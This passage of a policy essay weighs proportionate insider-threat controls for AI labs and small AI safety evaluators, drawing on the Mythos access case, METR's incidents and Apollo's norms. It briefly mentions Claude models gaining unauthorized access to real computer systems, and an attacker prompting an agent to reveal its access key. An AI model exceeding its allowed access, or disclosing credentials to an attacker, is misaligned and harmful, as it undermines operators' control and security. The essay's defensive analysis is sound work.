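Compartmentalization also slows research when someone who could solve a problem does not know that a colleague is facing it. Groves's scientists made this complaint during the Manhattan Project. Nobody has measured this slowdown at an AI lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 people in their workshop, mostly security specialists, and listed only one with expertise in AI research. The participants agreed that strict measures were protective but burdensome, and disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden.

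A lab could also lose people it needs. Just Security cites figures from MacroPolo, a group that tracked AI researchers, showing that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. MacroPolo also found that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at US institutions. Some of these researchers would leave if they expected colleagues to treat them as suspects, and China is recruiting them.

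Vetting creates its own security risk. The SL5 form would collect intimate details about every employee, including people with no access to models, and a foreign intelligence service that stole them could use them to choose whom to approach. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A lab should ask fewer questions of staff who can do less harm, and delete the answers when it no longer needs them.

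Companies that spend heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not. Nevo also points out that if a foreign state stole a model, much of the harm would fall on the public rather than the company. These are good arguments for common rules, which would keep careful labs from being put at a disadvantage. They do not show that every lab needs level 5 today, and Nevo recommends that the country develop the tools first and decide later when to use them.

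### When a safety concern looks like a leak

Monitoring can also discourage employees from reporting dangers that the lab needs to know about. An employee preparing such a report may copy documents, contact outsiders and argue with managers, and an insider-threat program might flag all of these actions. Compartmentalization makes it harder for colleagues to share what they know and discover the danger.

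OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 shows how hard it can be to distinguish leaking from raising a security concern. That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had warned in a memo that OpenAI's security was far too weak to keep foreign actors from stealing model weights or important research secrets. He said he received a formal warning for sharing the memo with some board members after a security incident.

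OpenAI later fired him for leaking. He said the alleged leak was a document about future safety measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He also said the company told him it would have given him only a warning if he had not written the security memo.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated his concerns but that they had not led to his departure. She also disputed his description of the company's security, and said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told its board about it before he joined.

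The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can legitimately punish someone for sending confidential plans outside, even to safety researchers. But if the company also held a warning to the board against the employee, it punished the employee for reporting a security weakness to the people who oversee it. Frits Veerman's dismissal raised a similar problem.

OpenAI also used agreements under which departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they criticized the company. It dropped these terms after they became public in May 2024. Any restrictions a lab imposes on people who have left SenL-5 jobs should protect secrets without preventing criticism.

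Some employees who report safety risks now have more legal protection. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who assess or manage critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections do not cover sending documents to outside researchers or journalists. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act separately protects people who give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

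Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place whistleblower protection at level 2, alongside the first limits on sharing research. This order is right because employees need a safe way to object before a lab restricts whom they can talk to. The complaint channel should sit outside the systems that the insider-threat team monitors. When an alert concerns someone who has raised a complaint, people who do not report to the criticized managers should decide what to do. The lab should also write down what staff may send to outside researchers, so that it cannot invent the rule after a dispute.

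### Which controls suit which jobs

The SL5 scheme rightly starts from what a job allows someone to do, but its questionnaire is too demanding for ordinary staff. A lab could reasonably begin with the following controls and add more if it had specific evidence of a threat.

| Job | Vetting | Access | Monitoring and duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with no access to models or research | Identity and past employers | No sensitive systems or meeting rooms | Normal account logs |
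| Researchers and engineers | Also a yearly declaration of outside work, funding and talent programs | Their own projects' code, and models through an interface that does not release the weights | Alerts for large transfers, and quick advice on invitations and approaches |
| Testers of unreleased models or models without safeguards | Also a review of relevant foreign contacts and conduct | Only the models they are testing | Records of what they ask and what the model answers |
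| System administrators, security and facilities staff | The same as for the most sensitive material they can reach | Temporary access for each task, or an escort | Someone outside their team reviews their logs |
| People who can move weights or disable safeguards | Also interviews with referees, checks of finances and, where available, government help | A few dozen people at most, with a two-person rule | Close monitoring on those systems, and clear duties after leaving |

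Researchers' declarations would not catch a determined liar, but they take little effort and give honest people a routine occasion to mention a strange offer. Labs should ask a researcher about an alert before suspending them.

The stricter checks at the bottom of the table are easier to justify because they affect few people, who could accept them as a condition of a particular job or decline the job and keep working elsewhere in the lab. Even for these jobs, a lab should rely more on the two-person rule and on limits to how fast data can leave than on its judgment of anyone's character. Those controls restrain all employees, so the lab does not need to know who is honest.

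Two-person rules and transfer alerts do little to protect the plans that executives and their assistants discuss. Locked meeting rooms, regular searches for recording devices and smaller meetings would help more, and none of these requires the lab to investigate anyone's private life.

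## Proportionate controls for small AI safety groups

None of the insiders in the earlier cases worked at an AI safety group, so those cases don't show how often outsiders try to recruit people at these groups. The argument for controls has to rest on what the groups hold and on security failures at organizations that do similar work.

### The contractor and Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release because of its skill at cyberattacks. It offered the model to a group of large companies and about 40 other organizations so they could test their systems. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

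One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group used that person's credentials and found the model partly through details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* adds that the group guessed the model's online address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. They reportedly avoided cyberattack tasks to escape notice.

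Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor. It does not appear to have published its findings. The public account comes largely from one anonymous source, who showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

An employee of an outside evaluator had legitimate access, and outsiders benefited from it. That resembles insider recruitment, but the reports don't establish whether the employee shared the credentials willingly, and they mention no foreign government. The outsiders seem to have been curious about unreleased models.

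Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that David Lindner, a security executive, thought a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people across the companies involved probably had access. The number of people with access matters, but so does what a credential allows. If the contractor's login had worked only from one approved computer, the employee could not have shared it so easily.

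### What safety groups hold

| Asset | Who might want it | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials for unreleased models, or for models without safeguards | Anyone who wants to misuse the model or study a rival's | Until they expire |
| Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Competitors, and people looking for a model that can help them do harm | Often until the developer publishes its own results |
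| Unpublished weaknesses in safeguards | Anyone who wants to get around them | Until the developer fixes them |
| Release dates, training details and incidents inside labs | Competitors, investors and foreign services | From days to years |
| Contacts at labs | Recruiters | Years |

Most safety groups do not hold model weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defense institute RUSI, divides evaluators' access into three levels. At the first, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers. The second adds partial access to the model's workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. The third includes the weights.

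In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta could not take them back after that. If researchers use a model through a login instead, the lab can cancel their access.

Hurel and colleagues rate question-and-answer access and evaluation results as the least risky kinds of access overall. But they consider evaluation results very prone to accidental exposure and moderately useful to someone trying to get around a model's safeguards. The team based these ratings on judgment, with help from 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

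A safety group can also be a more efficient target than a lab, because one well-placed recruit at an evaluator might learn about unreleased models from several competitors, while a recruit at a lab learns mainly about that lab. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, gives a similar list in its job advertisement *AI Security Researcher*.

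Evaluators may also see labs' mistakes. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced plans for METR to review incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A thorough review could require details that Anthropic has not made public.

### What METR and Apollo Research do

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can run it or read its outputs. They refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Each evaluation also has its own private copy of the relevant code.

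METR runs background and reference checks when hiring. New employees practice answering awkward questions from someone playing a curious outsider. In its confidentiality policy, METR warns that information can leak in small ways, such as through a meeting title on a room-booking screen, poor soundproofing, or an employee's bet on a prediction market about something they know from work. METR designed these measures mainly to prevent accidental leaks in conversation and through its computer systems, but they also limit what an insider could learn.

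An outside auditor examined METR's controls when the organization had about 30 staff. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) describes quarterly reviews of who can access what, and a rule that the author of a change to the main evaluation system cannot approve it. The auditor judged whether the controls were suitably designed on August 1, 2025, but did not test whether people followed them over time.

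Two incidents in 2026 tested these controls. In March, according to METR (2026), a researcher ran AI agents on a personal server, and a bug in the researcher's app silently turned off its login check. An attacker found the server, prompted an agent to reveal its access key, and used it to run public models for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000 without the free credits the developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use large amounts of computing and nobody was paying a bill.

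In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their logins. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database of evaluation results. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but it included some outputs from restricted models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

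Neither incident involved a recruited insider, but both are relevant to how a group divides information. The March attacker reached only public models because the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive. The May exposure happened because someone had put restricted data in the wrong place, so a group should occasionally check that its data is in the right compartments.

Apollo Research also limits sensitive information to as few people as practical. Under Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), every new project starts at the most private level, and staff must justify sharing it more widely. Anyone with a financial interest in a lab stays out of Apollo's evaluation of that lab.

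### A test of proportion

A control is proportionate if the harm it prevents is greater than everything it costs:

p × H × r > M + T + B

Here p is the chance that an insider leaks the asset in a given year, H is the harm from a leak, and r is the share of that harm the control removes. On the other side, M is money, T is lost openness and trust, and B is the burden on innocent people.

Nobody can measure most of these, but the formula can show how likely a leak must be for a control to be worthwhile. Suppose a control costs the equivalent of $20,000 a year, counting everything, and would halve the harm from a $5 million leak. It is worth having if the yearly chance of a leak is above 0.8% ($20,000 ÷ $2.5 million). A group that thinks the chance is nearer 0.1% would do better with a cheaper control.

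The burden of a control grows with the number of people it covers, but the harm those people could do depends on what they can access. Intrusive checks are therefore hard to justify for everyone and easier to justify for the few with sensitive access. H should also include harm to the lab and the public, because a safety group that counted only its own losses would protect a lab's secrets too little.

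### A 25-person evaluation group

For a group of 25 people that evaluates unreleased models for two labs and holds no model weights, the SL5 draft's five levels of staff would be excessive, but three would be manageable.

| Tier | People | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 staff and visiting fellows | Public models, the group's methods and most of its code |
| 2 | 8 researchers, in two teams of four | One lab's unreleased model, its outputs and the weaknesses they find |
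| 3 | The director, the head of partnerships and the system administrator | The labs' plans and contracts (the first two), or every system (the administrator) |

The director does not need access to the unreleased models to run the group, and so has no login for them. The administrator is in the top tier because they can reset every password and therefore read everything.

Each lab's model is then open to five people, the four researchers on its team and the administrator. At the same illustrative risk of 1% per person as in the frontier-lab example, the chance that at least one person with access worked for an outside party would be about 22% if all 25 could open the model. Limiting access to five lowers it to about 5% without anyone having to investigate a colleague.

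| Control | All 25 | Tiers 2 and 3 only | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring checks | Identity, past employers, two references | A referee the candidate did not choose | Polygraphs, personality tests, exclusion by nationality |
| Disclosure | Outside work, funding and investments, once a year | Work trips that someone else pays for | Permission for family visits |
| Separate projects | Open methods | One lab per researcher | Secrecy for work on public models |
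| Access logs | Login records | Alerts for large exports | Reading private messages |
| Credentials | Expire every three months | Expire weekly, and work on one computer | Shared logins |
| Two-person approval | Changes to shared systems | Exports, new access and changes to logs | Everyday research |
| Reporting approaches | Two named contacts, one outside the group | The same | Punishment for honest late reports |
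| Departures | Access ends the same day | Review of recent exports | Bans on criticism |

### Checks and disclosures

Checking identity and past employers costs little and would catch a history as false as George Koval's. The group should look up each employer's telephone number independently, since a candidate who invents a job can also have someone pose as the manager. It should also ask each referee how they know the candidate, and whether they have worked together or the referee has only heard good things. The answers would show whether several recommendations all trace back to one person.

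METR's *Careers* describes paid work trials that usually last about two days and take place in person. These mainly test ability, but they also make it harder for one person to pass the interviews and another to turn up for the job. Strangers have also falsely claimed to be recruiting for METR, so it asks anyone unsure about an offer to write to its hiring address. This precaution takes little effort and would suit any group whose name might attract young researchers.

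Polygraphs are clearly disproportionate, since a test sensitive enough to catch most spies would put about four innocent people in this group under suspicion. Personality tests have the same weakness, and few small groups could interpret the results.

Conflict-of-interest forms are worth requiring from everyone because they are useful even if there is no spy. Evaluators need to show that they judge labs fairly. METR, for instance, accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A few questions on a yearly form can cover outside jobs, investments, grants and talent programs. Some groups go further. Apart Research, a safety research organization, requires staff to disclose romantic relationships that create a conflict. That is reasonable for a manager and someone they supervise, but a small group does not need a general register of friendships.

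When someone else funds a work trip, people in the upper tiers should tell the group who is hosting and paying. They should not have to ask permission, since the GE engineer hid his trip to Nanjing partly because he expected his employer to refuse. The group can also lend travelers a laptop with nothing sensitive on it, which protects them without anyone asking where they are going or whom they will see.

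### Access and approval

Separating the two lab projects is the most useful control in the example, but it stops the teams from comparing odd findings. They can reduce this problem by sharing methods, code and results from public models, and withholding only what would identify or expose an unreleased model. Apollo's rule that every project starts at the most private level protects better against mistakes. In a group of 25, however, it would probably make people ask permission too often, so the rule could apply only to projects that involve a lab's confidential material.

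Secrecy should also have an end date. Once a lab releases a model and publishes its test results, most of the evaluation can move to the lowest tier. Otherwise the restricted folders keep growing, and after a few years staff no longer remember why many of them are restricted.

Short-lived credentials do almost no damage to trust because they treat everyone alike. If the attacker in METR's March incident spent evenly over the three weeks, a key that expired after one week would have cut the loss from about $600,000 to $200,000. This assumes that the attacker could not get the replacement key, which is uncertain because they had also set up a way back into the server. Expiry would not have prevented the Mythos access. According to The Next Web, the person involved still worked for the contractor, so the credentials would have renewed as usual. Tying each login to one approved computer deals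 better with that case.

Logs are worth keeping for everyone, but someone has to review the alerts, which is a reason to limit alerts to people in the upper tiers. If alerts wrongly flag 1% of the people they cover each week, covering all 25 people would produce 13 false alarms a year (25 × 52 × 0.01), while covering only the 11 in the upper tiers would produce about six. Six short conversations a year are tolerable if the first question is "What were you working on?" and nobody loses access while answering. The administrator should not be the only person who can read or delete the logs, so a copy should go to an outside provider that the administrator does not control.

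Two-person approval suits the few actions that would do the most damage, such as exporting a model's full transcripts or giving someone new access. In a group that hires through friends, a planted insider might have recommended the second person, so neither approver should have recommended the other.

Someone also has to manage these controls. METR's *Chief Information Security Officer*, another job advertisement, offered $402,048 to $578,583 a year. In a group of 25, that salary alone would come to between $16,000 and $23,000 per person. The expense may be sensible for METR, which faces persistent attackers and holds several labs' secrets. The group in the example could instead have one employee spend a day a week on security and pay an outside firm for testing and emergencies. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends a committee with people from physical security, human resources, IT,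 legal and privacy, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance*. In a group of 25, two employees and an outside adviser could do the committee's job.

### Reporting without blame

A channel for reporting recruitment approaches might protect a group more than any of the technical controls, since the targeted researcher is often the only person who knows that anything has happened. Under no-blame reporting, the group does not punish people for being approached, for replying, or for taking months to mention it. People lose that protection if they lie about the approach or knowingly hand over secrets.

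The report can be three lines long, saying who made contact, what they wanted and what they offered. It should go to one of two named people, one of them outside the group, perhaps a board member or a counterpart at another organization. In a group of 25, the named person inside the group may well be a close friend of whoever the report concerns. Frits Veerman kept his first warnings vague for that reason, and he lost his job after making clearer ones.

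Whoever receives a report should reply within a day and explain what will happen next. If the report concerns a lab's information, they have to tell the lab, so they cannot promise complete secrecy, only that they will share the reporter's name with as few people as possible. If the report names a colleague, they should record what the reporter saw separately from what the reporter concluded, and look for an innocent explanation before restricting anyone's access.

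METR already has some of these habits. Staff point out possible lapses in a dedicated chat channel, managers praise people who handle confidences carefully, and the organization keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its account of the March incident explained a researcher's mistake without naming them. A shared chat channel works well for slips like these, but staff are unlikely to use it to report that a friend has been asking strange questions.

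Groups should also send one another short warnings about recruitment attempts, without naming the people approached. These would show whether one recruiter had written to several groups.

### When people leave

METR's 2025 rules gave its operations staff up to three days to remove a departing employee's access. That delay hardly matters for email, but it is too long for someone who can run an unreleased model. The group in the example should close accounts with model access on the person's last day, and collect or wipe their computer. For visiting fellows, it can set the end date when it creates the account.

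Before anyone in the upper tiers leaves, a second person should review what they exported over the previous month. Linwei Ding downloaded his files shortly before he resigned. If the group does this for every departure, the review is not an accusation against anyone.

Researchers who change jobs legally and on good terms are probably a more common risk than spies. Safety researchers often move to frontier labs, and someone who has spent three months testing one lab's unreleased model may take what they learned to a job at its competitor. Researchers should tell the group when they enter serious talks with a lab, and the group should then stop giving them new confidential material from that lab's rivals. The group should not treat such talks as disloyalty, or people will hide them.

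### Would formality destroy trust?

Small groups work quickly because members can ask anyone anything, and rules cannot replace that openness. Badly designed controls would do real damage, particularly if people started to wonder what their colleagues were reporting about them. People also accept lower pay or long hours at a small organization partly because their colleagues trust them, and T in the formula is meant to account for the loss of that trust.

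But most of the proposed controls do not ask members to judge one another. Credentials expire for everyone, including the director. Checking every candidate's references is less insulting than checking them only when someone feels uneasy about a particular candidate. Informal vetting also disadvantages people outside the right university or social circle, who may never get a recommendation.

METR's experience shows that an organization of about 30 people can work with codenames, separate projects and background checks, but not how much faster or happier its researchers would be without them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay about frontier labs, recommends surveying employees about how security would affect their work and designing controls around the answers. A group of 25 can do this in an afternoon and drop a rule after six months if its burden has outweighed its benefit.

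### Can a small group resist a state?

A small group cannot resist a determined intelligence service. The same essay puts security at frontier companies at roughly RAND's level 3, which is not meant to stop a capable state, and a nonprofit with one part-time security employee will do worse. A reference check would not help if an intelligence service threatened the researcher's family two years later.

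However, attackers far weaker than a determined state cause many losses. The Mythos group needed a contractor's login and a good guess, and METR's March attacker needed an unprotected website. Simple controls address such attacks and also make a state's work harder. With these controls, an intelligence service that recruits one researcher in the example gets access to one lab's model for as long as the credentials last, instead of indefinite access to two labs' models. It may also have to recruit a second person to export the full transcripts.

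A small group should tell labs about this limit. If a lab wants protection against a major intelligence service, it should keep the material on its own systems and let evaluators work there, or give the work only to an organization with government support.

### Holding fewer secrets

Many safety groups can avoid the problem by holding less material worth stealing. A team that studies public models has little worth stealing apart from its unpublished findings, and may need only a login page and ordinary hiring checks. Even evaluators can ask for only the access a particular test requires, as Hurel and colleagues recommend. They can also delete raw outputs when they finish, which burdens nobody and prevents insiders from stealing those files later.

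Safety groups need some secrets to do their work. A researcher who can only query a model may misjudge why it behaves as it does, and a test that begins after release cannot influence the release. RUSI's summary of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Keeping everything on the lab's systems may also let the lab watch which tests the evaluator runs, and an evaluator that deletes its transcripts cannot defend a disputed result.

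As a compromise, the lab can store the transcripts for an agreed period while the evaluator keeps a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the transcripts. The evaluator keeps its findings and can later prove which transcripts they are based on, provided the contract guarantees it access to the originals. Before each new project, the group should ask whether it could answer the project's question with less access. If it needs the access but cannot afford to protect it, it should turn the project down.
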